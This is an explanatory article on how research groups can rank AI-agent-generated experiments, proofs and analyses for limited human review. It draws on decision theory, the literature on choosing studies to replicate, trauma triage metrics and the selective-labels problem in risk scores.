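# Risk-based triage of AI-generated experiments and results for human attention

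## What it means to triage results, and how triage is scored

Triage means sorting items by how urgently or how closely they need attention when there is not enough attention for all of them. In medicine, staff at a crowded hospital or a disaster site use triage to decide whom to treat first. Research now has a similar problem because AI agents (language models connected to software tools and run in a loop) can produce experiments, proofs, analyses, draft papers and code changes faster than people can read them. Someone has to choose, by judgment or with a scoring rule, which of these results people will read carefully.

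In a hypothetical research group, agents finish 1,000 results a week and staff can read 100 of them closely. Real research projects face the same kind of imbalance. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, describe giving commercial coding agents a statement of scope, some papers and tools, and an instruction to make progress and not stop. Within a day, one run had produced more notes than the two researchers could read in a week. After a few weeks they had 45 potential papers and 8 proposed experimental programmes. Reviewing all of them would take about 160 working days if each took three, and they think three days is probably too few. They also cite ScientistTwo, an automated research system that generated 86 papers, of which human reviewers read 33. OpenAI's release of 722 mathematical manuscripts in October 2026 is a larger example of the same problem.

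Achim (2026), in *The Verification Bottleneck*, models peer review under generative AI and warns that the obvious shortcut of reading whatever looks most promising may be becoming less reliable, because the visible features editors use for a first screening may now indicate less about the quality of the work. A group that cannot judge results by appearance needs an explicit criterion for ranking them.

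### Five grounds for ranking

Scientists faced a similar choice before AI agents, when they chose which published studies to repeat. Pittelkow, Field and colleagues (2023), in *The process of replication target selection in psychology*, mention one project with more than 2,000 candidate brain-imaging studies, in a field that replicates roughly 1% of its work. An earlier review that they build on found four recurring considerations: value or impact, uncertainty, quality, and cost. For AI-generated results, it is useful to divide these into consequence for later decisions, surprise, novelty, irreversibility and estimated chance of error. Cost then limits how many of the ranked results people can read.

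*Consequence* means how much later work or action depends on the result. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology used citations as a stand-in for it. *An open investigation of the reproducibility of cancer biology research* explains that the project drew its candidates from the most cited cancer papers of 2010 to 2012, reasoning that a finding without impact does not need replication.

*Surprise* is the distance between a result and what someone believed beforehand. *AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) measures it by asking a language model several times whether a hypothesis is true, running the experiment, and asking again after showing the model the findings. The answers give a prior and a posterior distribution for the belief θ. Surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, D(posterior ‖ prior), counted only when the expected belief crosses 0.5. If 8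 of 10 answers are "true" before the experiment and 1 of 10 after it, the expected belief falls from 0.75 to about 0.45, so the result counts as surprising.

A result's surprise score depends heavily on whose beliefs it is compared with, and on when in the run those beliefs are measured. The original system compared every result with the model's initial beliefs, without updating them for what the run had already found. In *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues, 2026), experts reviewed results that the system had scored as surprising. They judged that earlier discoveries from the same run already substantially implied 13 of the 44 results in neuroscience and 8 of the 32 in social science.

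*Novelty* is different from surprise, because a result can surprise a reader and still be decades old. The Erdős problems, a large set of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and now catalogued online, include several examples. In their part of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke report that ten problems the catalogue had not marked as solved already had published solutions. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), another "open" problem for which an AI system produced a proof, number 397, turned out to be a question from a 2012 Chinese olympiad selection test. A novelty score is therefore reliable only if the literature search behind it was thorough.

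*Irreversibility* is how hard it would be to undo the consequences of a wrong result. Gusev and Bernal Neira want fields to demand more evidence where failure would be costly or hard to reverse. For example, if an analysis would lead a laboratory to use up its last tissue samples from a finished trial, a person should read it before anyone thaws the samples. A simulation needs this check less because the laboratory can rerun it overnight if it is faulty.

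The *estimated chance of error* comes last. In the repliCATS project, groups of experts follow a structured procedure to predict whether published claims are reliable. *Predicting reliability through structured expert elicitation with the repliCATS* lists allocating scarce replication effort as one possible use of these predictions.

These grounds can rank the same results differently. One draft from the agent swarms claims to disprove a published conjecture in optimisation, and its main result has a proof in Lean, a proof assistant in which a computer checks every step. A group that ranks by consequence would check this draft before a minor bound that exists only in an agent's notes, with no formal proof, but a group that ranks by chance of error would check the bound first. The draft could still be wrong, because nobody has yet confirmed that the Lean statement matches its claim. A group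 also cannot assume that one ground will predict another, since *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* reports that citations do not predict whether a psychology finding replicates.

The choice of criterion also changes which results people read. When AutoDiscovery searched for Bayesian surprise, 67% of the hypotheses it found surprised human experts, compared with 21% when it searched for results that a language model rated useful. AutoDiscovery was choosing what to investigate, so the gap might differ if it re-ranked a fixed set of results. One way to combine consequence with chance of error is to estimate how much better a decision is likely to turn out if someone checks the result first. Decision theorists call this the value of information.

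### Looking for errors and looking for discoveries

"Triage of AI results" can refer to two different tasks, and confusing them causes harm. Readers may want to find the few errors in a set of results that are nearly all sound, or the few valid results in a set that are nearly all invalid.

Triage of routine data analysis can resemble a hunt for rare errors. Two annotators reviewed 175 experiments from one AutoDiscovery run and judged about 98% valid and about 98% faithfully implemented, though the run covered a single dataset and the analyses were simple. On hard open problems, successes can be rare instead. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) tested five AI systems on 68 open conjectures with a budget of $300 per problem; the best system resolved two and the other four resolved none. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a screening of 700 conjectures labelled open, in which AI and then human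 experts classed 13 as addressed, eight of them by solutions already in the literature. The survey warns against reading 13 in 700 as a success rate, because the figure mixes proofs with solutions found in the literature and relies on the catalogue's unverified labels.

The effect of a miss depends on whether readers are looking for errors or discoveries. A missed error leaves a wrong result in circulation, and later work may build on it. When readers miss a discovery, they discard a valid result. This adds nothing false to the record, but the group loses what it ran the agents to find and may never know.

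Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, build their method around the search for discoveries. They fix a ceiling on the false-rejection rate, the share of valid results that an automatic filter throws away, and then ask the filter to reject as many invalid results as possible. If p is the share of valid results, r the share of invalid results rejected and f the false-rejection rate, the number of readings per valid result kept is

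1 + (1 − p)(1 − r) / (p(1 − f)).

Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidate proofs are valid, and the staff can read 100 proofs a week. A filter that rejects 80% of the invalid proofs and loses 10% of the valid ones would pass 45 valid and 190 invalid proofs. The staff would read about 5.2 proofs for each valid one, compared with 20 without the filter, but 235 proofs are still more than they can read in a week. To reduce the total to 100, the filter would have to reject about 94% of the invalid proofs while still losing only 10% of the valid ones.

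### One week of results, scored

Go back to the hunt for errors, and suppose that 50 of the week's 1,000 results are wrong. The *base rate* of error is 5%, so staff who pick their 100 readings at random will meet about 5 wrong results. Now suppose they read the 100 results that a risk score ranks highest, and the week comes out like this:

| | Wrong | Sound | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Read closely | 30 | 70 | 100 |
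| Not read closely | 20 | 880 | 900 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The score's *sensitivity* is 60%, because 30 of the 50 wrong results reached a reader. Its *positive predictive value* is 30%, because 30 of the 100 flagged results were wrong. That is six times the rate from random reading, but 20 errors still get through. Even a perfect score could not raise the predictive value above 50% at this workload, since there are only 50 errors to find. The table also assumes that readers recognise the errors they see. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite evidence that human reviewers miss most deliberately inserted errors. If the staff recognise half of the errors they read, they will catch 15 instead of 30.

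Accuracy, the share of results classified correctly, is close to useless here because this score classifies 910 of 1,000 results correctly, while a score that flagged nothing would classify 950 correctly.

The 20 missed errors are *undertriage*, less attention than an item needed, and the 70 sound results that were read closely are *overtriage*. People calculate rates of both by dividing by different totals, a well-known problem in trauma medicine. Linder, Holmberg and colleagues (2019) studied the rules by which five Swedish hospitals call out a full trauma team, in *A prospective stepped wedge cohort evaluation of the new national trauma team*. Under the old rules, 50 severely injured patients did not get a full team. They were 4.8% of the 1,037 patients who got a smaller team or none, and 53.8% of the 93 who were severely injured. In the research group, the 20 missed errors are 2.2% of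 the unread results or 40% of the errors.

The choice of total can reverse a trend. After the Swedish rules changed, undertriage rose from 4.8% to 7.1% by one method and fell from 53.8% to 49.4% by the other, though neither change was statistically significant. The total in the first calculation shrank because the new rules called out far fewer small teams. A group that wants to know how many of its errors escape needs the number of escaped errors as a share of all errors.

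A *threshold* is the score above which someone reads a result. Lowering it catches more errors but wastes more readings. *Simple modification of trauma mechanism alarm criteria published for the TraumaNetwork DGU®* calculated that a stricter cut-off on one measure of consciousness at a Swiss trauma centre would have prevented 28 needless alarms but missed 9 additional severely injured patients. Surgeons tolerate far more overtriage (needless alarms) than undertriage (missed patients) when setting thresholds, because missing a patient can be fatal, while a needless alarm only takes up staff time. A research group that can read only 100 results a week has less freedom, because the hundredth-highest score sets its threshold.

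*AUROC* doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that the score ranks a randomly chosen wrong result above a randomly chosen sound one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *A prospective study comparing two methods of pre-hospital triage for trauma* calls a tool poor below 0.7 and good above 0.81. Such labels are of little help in predicting how many errors staff will catch when they can check only a fixed number of results. In the example, there are 47,500 ways to pair a wrong result with a sound one, and the table shows which ranks higher in only some of those pairs. If the 30 caught errors are at the bottom of the flagged hundred and the 20 missed ones are at the end of the list, the AUROC is 0.56. If the caught errors are at the top and the missed ones are just below the cut, it is 0.97. The staff catch the same 30 errors in both cases. Nie and colleagues make a related complaint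 about the search for discoveries, where what matters is how a filter performs when it discards almost no valid results, but AUROC averages over all settings.

*Calibration* measures how closely stated probabilities match actual outcomes. If 30 of the 100 flagged results are wrong, a score that gives each a 30% chance of being wrong is well calibrated for that group. If the score gives each a 90% chance instead, the ranking and all the figures above could stay the same, but staff who weigh the chance of error against the harm would be using a probability three times too high.

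A score's predictive value depends on how common errors are, so it does not carry over to settings with a different error rate. If the agents improved until only 5 results in 1,000 were wrong, and the score still caught 60% of errors and flagged 7.4% of sound results, it would flag about 76 results. Only 3 of those would be wrong, a predictive value of 4%.

All of this assumes that the group knows about the 20 errors nobody read, which it would not. The Swedish trauma registry records severely injured patients whether or not they triggered an alarm, so missed cases can be identified. There is no such record of wrong proofs that nobody read. Gusev and Bernal Neira propose that experts check a random sample of what agents have accepted and publish the error rate. Even then, with 28 wrong results among the 1,000, a random sample of 100 would contain no errors about one time in twenty.

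### What different kinds of evidence can show

Evidence on triage comes from several fields and varies in strength. A theoretical model such as Achim's shows what follows from its assumptions, but those assumptions may not hold in a real laboratory. In laboratory experiments, researchers can isolate a cause by planting known errors and varying what readers expect, but the tasks are usually short and have little at stake.

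Randomised trials are the best evidence that a way of dividing the work changes the outcome. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) summarises a trial in which 103 teams checked whether research could be reproduced. Human-only teams scored 94%, AI-assisted teams 91% and AI-led teams about 37%. The comparison is sound for the AI tools those teams had, but later tools may do better. Trials are also hard to arrange. Linder and colleagues wanted one, but the ethics board required consent from every patient before randomisation, so they compared periods before and after the rules changed. The old rules were in force mostly in autumn and winter and the new ones in spring and summer, so seasonal differences may have affected the comparison.

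Accuracy studies compare a score with a reference verdict and produce figures like those in the table, but they do not show that people make better decisions with the score. External validation repeats the comparison on data from places or times not used to build the score, and its result often matters more than the original. Back-tests run a score over old records, which is easy, but the records contain only the errors that people found. Logs record what people did with a warning, and surveys record what they say they did, but neither shows whether a dismissed warning was correct.

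Benchmarks have known answers, so they allow fair comparison between systems. But their designers choose the mix of valid and invalid items, so a predictive value measured on one benchmark will not hold for a different mix. Case reports, including those on the Erdős problems, show that something can happen but not how often. Official documents show what an organisation has promised or admitted, but other evidence is needed to establish whether its staff keep the promise.

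## Theory of which results are worth checking

### What information is worth

Checking a result takes time, and the value of the information it produces depends on what the reader does with it. Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) distinguishes perfect information, which would settle a question, from sample information, which only reduces the doubt.

Suppose someone must choose an action a without knowing the truth θ, and u(a, θ) is the payoff. The expected value of perfect information is

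E[maxₐ u(a, θ)] − maxₐ E[u(a, θ)].

The first term is the average payoff for a person who learns θ before choosing, and the second is the best average payoff for a person who chooses without knowing θ. For sample information, the person learns only the outcome x of a check, so the first term becomes Eₓ[maxₐ E(u(a, θ) | x)], which is the best average payoff given each outcome, averaged over the possible outcomes.

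If the same action is best whatever the check shows, the two terms are equal and the check is worth nothing, however uncertain the result is. For example, an agent's doubtful analysis isn't worth an hour of checking if the group has already abandoned the project. The value of a check also has to be worked out before anyone knows what it will show. In lecture notes from *ECE 307*, a University of Illinois course on engineering decisions, an investor who already favours a high-risk stock hears from an infallible expert that the market will rise, and still buys the stock. The forecast didn't change the decision, but it could still have been worth paying for because the expert might have predicted a fall.

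In a 1966 paper reprinted in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984), Ronald Howard calculates these values for a company bidding on a contract. The company's cost could be anything from 0 to 1 and the lowest rival bid anything from 0 to 2, with all values equally likely. Its best bid is 5/4, which gives an expected profit of 27/96. Howard then supposes that a clairvoyant offers to reveal one of the unknowns. Learning the cost would raise expected profit by only 1/96, but learning the rival bid would raise it by 27/96. The rival bid's range is only twice as wide as the cost's, but knowing the bid is far more useful because the company can then bid just below its rival or stay out.

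Howard uses the value of clairvoyance, or perfect knowledge, as an upper bound on the value of any real investigation. If a perfect check of a result would be worth less than the hour it takes, the group can skip it without estimating how good its readers are at checking. Howard's 1967 sequel adds that these values are only averages. In his example, perfect knowledge of the cost would leave the company's profit unchanged with probability 19/32 and reduce it with probability 7/32. A group therefore can't judge a checking policy by whether one check turned out to be useful.

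### Ignore, check or trust

Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, applies similar reasoning to readers who have more papers than time. A paper is correct with probability ρ. Using a correct one gains the reader V, and using an incorrect one does damage D. Checking costs c and, in the basic model, always reveals the truth. The reader has three options:

- ignore the paper, for a payoff of 0;
- trust it unread, for ρV − (1 − ρ)D;
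- check it and use it only if it is correct, for ρV − c.

Checking is better than ignoring when ρV exceeds c, and better than trusting when (1 − ρ)D exceeds c. Readers should ignore papers with ρ below c/V, trust those with ρ above 1 − c/D, and check those in between. Once c reaches VD/(V + D), the two limits meet and checking is never better than both alternatives. Readers should then trust a paper if ρ is at least D/(V + D) and ignore it otherwise.

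The value of a perfect check follows from these payoffs. Without a check, the reader gets the larger of 0 and ρV − (1 − ρ)D. With a free and perfect check, the reader gets ρV. The difference is

min(ρV, (1 − ρ)D).

The first term applies to results that the reader would otherwise ignore, where a check can rescue a valid result. The second applies to results that the reader would otherwise use, where a check can prevent damage. The formula therefore covers the search for both discoveries and errors. Its value is largest at ρ = D/(V + D), where it equals VD/(V + D), which is Kuhle's limit on the cost of checking.

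When V = 1 and c = 0.2, consider a result that is 95% likely to be right. If D = 2, the upper limit is 0.90, so the reader should trust the result. Trusting has an expected value of 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85, compared with 0.75 for checking. If D = 20, the upper limit rises to 0.99 and the reader should check. The expected value of checking is still 0.75, but that of trusting falls to 0.95 − 1.00 = −0.05. A reader with no time to check would then do better to leave the result unused, even though it is very probably right.

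In Kuhle's model, ρ is the author's reputation, and V, D and the time a check takes are the same for every paper. AI agents make it necessary to extend the rule to single results. If one system produced all 1,000 of a group's weekly results, they would share one reputation, and the rule would give no reason to read one before another. The group would have to estimate ρ separately for each result, perhaps from a formal proof, a rerun of the code or an automatic filter. Kuhle's paper is purely theoretical, so it offers no evidence on how accurate such estimates would be.

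Real checks also miss errors. In a footnote, Kuhle lets a check detect an error with probability η, which changes the payoff from checking to ρV − (1 − ρ)(1 − η)D − c. Suppose readers catch half the errors, with V = 1, D = 20 and c = 0.2 as before. The range of ρ in which a result is worth checking shrinks from 0.20–0.99 to about 0.93–0.98. Below 0.93 the reader should ignore the result, because it would be too risky to use even if it passed such a weak check. For the result at 95%, the value of the check before subtracting c falls from 0.95 to 0.45.

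### Ranking by value per hour

Kuhle gives readers a fixed amount of attention and derives c from it, as the time a check takes multiplied by a *shadow price*, the value of one more unit of attention. When checks take different amounts of time, a group can divide the value of each check by the hours it needs, start with the highest figure and work down until the hours run out. The figure at which it stops is roughly its shadow price. Here are four invented results:

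| Result | ρ | V | D | Value of a perfect check | Hours | Value per hour |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Unexpected effect in one dataset | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Data-cleaning script used by many analyses | 0.95 | 1 | 20 | 0.95 | 2 | 0.48 |
| Routine plot | 0.95 | 1 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Claimed proof of an open conjecture | 0.05 | 30 | 30 | 1.50 | 20 | 0.08 |

Checking the proof is the most valuable check, but it ranks last in value per hour because reading the proof would take half a working week. With three hours available, the staff should check the unexpected effect and the script. If a proof assistant cut the reading time to two hours, the value per hour of checking the proof would rise to 0.75, and it would rank first.

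Ranking results one at a time can go wrong when several of them affect the same decision. In Howard's example, learning both the cost and the rival bid is worth 29/96, more than the 28/96 obtained by adding their separate values. The gap can be much wider. Suppose a theorem depends on two lemmas, each with an independent 50% chance of being right, and using the theorem gains 1 if both are right and loses 1 otherwise. Checking only one lemma is worth nothing, because even if it is right, the expected gain from using the theorem is zero. Checking both is worth 0.25. A group that scored the lemmas separately would never check either, so it should score results that are needed together as one item.

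### What happens as writing gets cheaper

The other half of Kuhle's model explains why unread papers accumulate. An author gains b₀ from each paper written and a further b if readers use it, but loses c_w n²/2 by writing n papers. An author whose papers have a probability u of being used therefore writes (b₀ + bu)/c_w of them. If c_w halves and readers behave as before, the number of papers doubles. Readers still have total attention A, and each check still takes κ of it, so the shadow price of attention rises. This raises c and narrows the range of papers worth checking, as readers ignore more authors with weak reputations and trust more authors with strong ones without checking.

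Kuhle illustrates this with V = 1, D = 2, b₀ = b = 1 and reputations spread evenly from 0 to 1. Solving the model's equation with A·c_w/κ = 0.75 gives a range of 0.35–0.82, and readers check about 52% of papers. If the cost of writing then falls to a tenth of its starting value, the range narrows to 0.64–0.68. Readers check the same number of papers as before, but that is only about 6% of the total because there are more than nine times as many papers. As the cost of writing approaches zero, so does the share they check, and in the limit they use a paper only if its author's reputation is at least 2/3.

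The range depends only on the ratio A·c_w/κ, so it narrows when writing costs fall, there are fewer readers or checks get slower, and it widens when checks get faster. In Kuhle's example, if AI reduces checking time at twice the exponential rate at which it reduces writing costs, readers can check every paper by the time writing costs have halved and checking time has fallen to a quarter. Readers could instead rely on AI summaries, but Kuhle finds that these can repeat errors shared by papers written with the same AI.

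The authors in Kuhle's model write more because they benefit from it, whereas AI agents produce more because someone leaves them running. The range of results worth checking narrows in both cases. If a group's output grows and its reading hours do not, the shadow price of those hours rises, and the group should skip some checks that were worthwhile before. This is uncomfortable at the top of the range, where readers would start trusting work they used to check even though it had become no more reliable.

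### Irreversible steps and widely used results

Economists have studied irreversibility mainly through land use. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) consider whether to develop a natural area when the value of preserving it is uncertain. Because development is permanent and preservation keeps the choice open, preservation has extra value if more information will arrive in the meantime. They call this *quasi-option value*, and it does not depend on risk aversion. Traeger's *What's the Option?* notes that postponing an irreversible project can be best even when its expected net value is positive.

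In the tissue-sample example from the previous section, the experiment is worth 1 if the analysis supporting it is right, which is 90% likely. If the laboratory can replace the samples, a wrong analysis wastes work worth 0.5. Running the experiment at once then has an expected value of 0.85, compared with 0.70 for checking the analysis first, because the check subtracts 0.2. If these are the last samples, a wrong analysis also destroys a future experiment worth 5, so D becomes 5.5. The expected value of running the experiment at once is still positive, at 0.35, but it is now lower than the 0.70 from checking first.

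Irreversibility also affects when to check. A laboratory that can replace its samples can start work and check the analysis next week, but if it is using its last samples, a check next week would come too late to save them. Delaying an irreversible step is not always right, however. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, notes that delay gains nothing if the ignorance cannot be resolved, and calls the size of any gain an empirical question. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) treats as unsettled whether the case for delay holds beyond the standard assumptions about benefits. Some of the literature uses "option value" more broadly, and *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent* splits this broader version into the value of new information and a value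 of postponement that exists even without uncertainty. Only the value of new information is a reason to check a result.

Dependent results also raise D, because the group may have to redo them all if the original is wrong. In AI-generated mathematics, an error can pass from one manuscript to the next. Suppose a result has D = 2 on its own and each later result that depends on it adds 1. With V = 1 and c = 0.2, a reader who is 95% confident in a result should trust it if it has no dependents and check it once it has three. The best time to check is before the dependent work begins, so the group has to predict which results others will build on.

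Citations are a rough guide to which published results other work depends on, though FORRT's *Choosing the Target Study*, part of a handbook on replication, warns that some papers may cite a study as a bad example. A group running its own agents can track dependencies more accurately by recording which files and lemmas each result uses.

### Choosing which studies to replicate

*Deciding What to Replicate* (Isager, van Aert and colleagues, 2021), from psychology, is the closest attempt to turn this theory into a working method. It defines the *replication value* of a claim as the claim's value multiplied by the current uncertainty about it. Uncertainty runs from 0, when people are sure that the claim is true or sure that it is false, to 1, when they think either is equally likely. One formula it suggests for uncertainty is 1 − 2|0.5 − P|, where P is a prediction market's estimate of the chance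 that the claim will replicate. The paper describes replication value as essentially identical to the expected value of perfect information.

Researchers already consider both value and uncertainty when they choose which studies to replicate. Isager reviewed 85 published replication reports, of which 68 explained their choice of study. Of those 68, 52 mentioned the value of the topic, 51 mentioned uncertainty, and only 4 mentioned low cost or feasibility. When Isager and colleagues invited other researchers to propose formulas for choosing studies, eight teams responded, and every formula combined some measure of value with some measure of uncertainty. Simpler rules leave out one factor, such as choosing highly cited studies without considering how uncertain their claims are, or choosing ambiguous studies without considering their value.

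Replication value and the value of a perfect check rank claims identically when V equals D for every claim. The rankings can differ sharply when errors do far more harm than correct results do good. Suppose two results both have V = 1 and D = 20, but one has a 50% chance of being right and the other a 95% chance. The uncertainty formula scores the first ten times as high. A perfect check is worth 0.50 for the first and 0.95 for the second, because the reader would have ignored the first anyway. Isager and colleagues acknowledge that a fuller definition might attach a negative value to being wrong. A group worried about harmful errors needs that fuller definition, because it would use only nearly certain results unchecked, and the uncertainty formula gives those low scores.

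A replication never removes all doubt, so replication value overstates the gain from replicating. Isager and colleagues argue that the ranking is still unbiased if the amount of doubt removed is unrelated to replication value, but accept that the scores then cannot show whether one study is twice as important as another. Ranking by value per hour requires that kind of comparison. They also warn that repeating a badly designed study may teach us nothing. Rerunning an AI agent's flawed code will likewise reproduce the flaw, so someone has to read the code instead.

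Isager and colleagues did not test whether their method improves the choice of studies. They say any formula will need validation and should at least give high scores to claims that researchers feel sure deserve replication, but they are unsure what a stricter test would look like. No later study seems to have shown that replicating the highest-scoring claims produces more useful knowledge than choosing claims another way. Agreement with researchers' existing choices would be weak evidence, since those choices may be poor. For example, 16 of the 68 explanations cited the replicators' own research interests. An AI research group could run a better test by randomly assigning its reading hours to either this ranking or its usual practice, then comparing how many later decisions each set of readings changed.

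### If the numbers are guesses

ρ, V and D all have to be guessed, because nobody knows them. Isager and colleagues call the value of a claim subjective and leave open how to measure it. How much this weakens the method depends on how wrong the guesses can be before the decision changes. The table keeps V = 1 and shows the value of a perfect check for different guesses of ρ and D. If a check uses resources worth 0.2 on the same scale, any result with a higher figure is worth checking.

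| Chance the result is right | D = 2 | D = 5 | D = 20 | D = 100 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| 0.995 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The decision to check the result with ρ = 0.95 and D = 20 is hard to overturn. If only one number changes, the decision holds for any D above 4, any V above about 0.21, or any ρ between 0.20 and 0.99. The decision to trust the same result when D = 2 is much more fragile, because it reverses if either the damage or the chance of error is more than twice the estimate.

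V matters least here, since it does not appear in the upper limit, 1 − c/D. It matters more in a search for discoveries, where it sets the lower limit. If ρ = 0.05, D = 20 and c = 0.2, a proof is worth checking only when V is above 4. A group that can't tell whether a theorem is worth 2 or 10 can't use the rule to decide whether to read the proof.

Wrongly skipping a check can also lose more than checking unnecessarily. An unnecessary check reduces the expected payoff by at most 0.2. If a group trusts the result at 95% because it believes D is 2, but D is really 20, it loses 0.80 in expected payoff. Because the payoffs are proportional to D, a group that is unsure of the damage can use its average. If D is either 2 or 20, checking becomes the better choice when the chance of 20 exceeds one in nine, because the average is then above 4.

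Some errors in the guesses cancel out in a ranking. If a group overestimates every D by the same factor, the order of the results it would otherwise trust stays the same. The order changes when it underestimates D for only some results, or when ρ is too high for one type of result. The ranking is especially sensitive to mistakes near the top of the ρ scale, where a drop from 0.99 to 0.95 means five times as many errors. Measuring ρ in this range also requires checking many results, because a random sample contains very few errors.

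## Theory of what happens when the risk score is wrong

A group that can read only 100 of its 1,000 weekly results will often use an automatic score to choose which ones. If the score is only noisy, the staff find fewer errors per result read than they could. If it is wrong in a consistent direction, they may find fewer errors than if they picked results at random.

### What a noisy score can still do

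*Epistemic Throughput* (Lei You, 2026) models a group that screens K results, which takes little effort per result, and verifies at most B of them, which takes much more. A share p of the results have the property the group is looking for. Screening gives a signal about each result, and J is the *mutual information* between the signal and the property, meaning the average number of bits by which the signal reduces uncertainty about whether a result has the property. Verification reveals without error whether a result has the property. The model assumes that the results are independent of one another and that nobody designed them to fool the screen.

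If the group verifies a fraction α = B/K, the hit rate (the screen's positive predictive value) is at most

p + √(ln 2 · J / (2α)).

This limit holds because a choice based on the signal can't contain more information about the property than the signal does. The limit is looser when α is small, because all of that information can then be used to pick out a few unusual results.

In the paper, the property is being informative, which means that verifying the result would reveal something about an underlying question. The limit on the hit rate applies equally to other yes-or-no properties, such as being wrong. If each informative result yields I bits about the question, the total gain is at most

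B · I · (p + √(ln 2 / 2) · √(JK/B)).

The first term is the gain from verifying at random, and the second is the most that screening can add. A useless screen has J = 0, which leaves only the first term.

Suppose 5% of 1,000 results are wrong and the staff read 100. Identifying all the wrong ones would take about 0.29 bits of information per result. A score carrying 0.001 bits per result could raise the hit rate, the share of the results read that are wrong, from 5% to at most 11%, but with bell-shaped scores it would reach about 6.5%. The limit is also loose for better scores. The flags in the first section's table carry about 0.06 bits per result, which would allow a hit rate of 51%, but the staff achieved 30%.

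Giving the screen more results to choose from may not help much either. If the staff still read 100 results while the pool grows from 1,000 to 100,000, the extra hits from a weak screen with bell-shaped scores don't quite double. They can grow much faster if a few results score far above the rest. If scores follow a Pareto distribution with exponent 4, for example, the extra hits increase about sixfold.

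A score beats random choice whenever the results it selects are wrong more often than the average result. Noise alone doesn't make a score worse than random choice. For example, outside researchers found that the Epic Sepsis Model, a hospital warning score, was much weaker than its developer had reported, but it still ranked patients better than chance. However, the formulas give only an upper limit, so they can't rule out a score that does worse than chance. A signal that ranks every result backwards has the same J as one that ranks them correctly.

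### Errors that the score cannot see

*Selective labels* arise when people learn the truth only about the items they chose to check. *The Selective Labels Problem* gives the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases them.

Suppose 60 of the group's 1,000 results are wrong. The score can detect one type of error, which accounts for 20 of them. The other 40 are analyses that leave out a necessary step. They look cleaner than average because there is less in them to question, so none of them are among the 100 results with the highest risk scores. The staff read those 100 and find 18 errors.

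The group's records now contain 18 errors, all of which the score flagged. Its sensitivity therefore appears to be 100% but is actually 30%, because 42 of the 60 errors are among the 900 results that nobody read. Retraining the score on the recorded errors wouldn't help, since they include none of the type it misses.

If the staff also read 50 of the other 900 results, chosen at random, they have about a 91% chance of finding at least one of the 42 errors, and about a 90% chance of finding at least one of the blind type. Finding one would show that the score's perfect record is false, and may help the staff learn what kind of error to look for. They can also roughly estimate the total number of errors: they read one in 18 of these results, so two errors in the sample would suggest about 36 in the whole 900. A group that can't read 50 at once could read 10 a week and have about the same chance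 over five similar weeks.

Random readings of the other 900 results find fewer errors per reading, because only 4.7% of those results are wrong, compared with 18% of the top 100. Following the score is still much better than chance for finding errors of any kind, since 100 random readings from the full 1,000 would find only about 6. However, about 4 of those 6 would be blind errors, and following the score finds none of these. If a blind error did more than four times as much harm as a visible one, reading at random would prevent more harm than following the score.

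Omissions are a realistic example of a blind type. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI models and two commercial review tools. Together they caught 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions. In one case, Litvak had deleted a paper's statements about preregistration and about reporting every measure. Litvak also considers correcting error counts by how often the systems catch each type, so that each error caught from a type with a 10% catch rate would count as ten. This fails for a type that no system catches, because its count is zero and multiplying it doesn't change that.

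### How selective checking can reverse a ranking

Staff sometimes read a result for reasons not included in the score's inputs, such as a colleague's doubts about the data. Choosing results this way can do more damage than leaving a type of error hidden.

Suppose results look either messy or clean. Messy results have a visible error in 15% of cases and a hidden one in another 5%. Clean results have a hidden error in 5% of cases and never a visible one. The staff read 60% of messy results, whether or not they are wrong. Because colleagues raise doubts, the staff also read 60% of the clean results with hidden errors, but only 5% of the other clean results.

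| Appearance | Share wrong among results read | Share wrong among results not read |
|---|---:|---:|
| Messy | 20% | 20% |
| Clean | 39% | 2% |

A score trained on the results that staff read would rate clean results as riskier than messy ones, but among the unread results, messy ones are riskier.

*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) derives this mechanism and tests for it in heart patients. Doctors confirm acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, with an invasive test that few patients get. Some forms of the syndrome may not show on an electrocardiogram (ECG). Three ECG-based models had AUROCs of 0.740 to 0.770 when predicting which tested patients would need a procedure to restore blood flow. Among untested patients, their AUROCs for serious cardiac events within 30 days were 0.381 to 0.478, below the 0.5 expected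 from random guessing.

The two groups' outcomes differ, which could explain some of the fall. But untested patients' ECGs did contain useful information, since models trained on three types of heart attack predicted the same events with AUROCs of 0.680 to 0.709. A model trained on unstable angina, which can occur without ECG changes, scored 0.310. In a simulation with strongly selective testing, the ranking fell below chance once undetectable cases made up about 35–40% of all cases. Random testing didn't cause a reversal.

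Statistical corrections offer limited help. In the simulation, reweighting the tested patients using only the information available to the model did not prevent the reversal. It worked only with the true testing probabilities, which depended partly on information the model lacked. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard corrections often fail even when the data include everything that influenced the decision.

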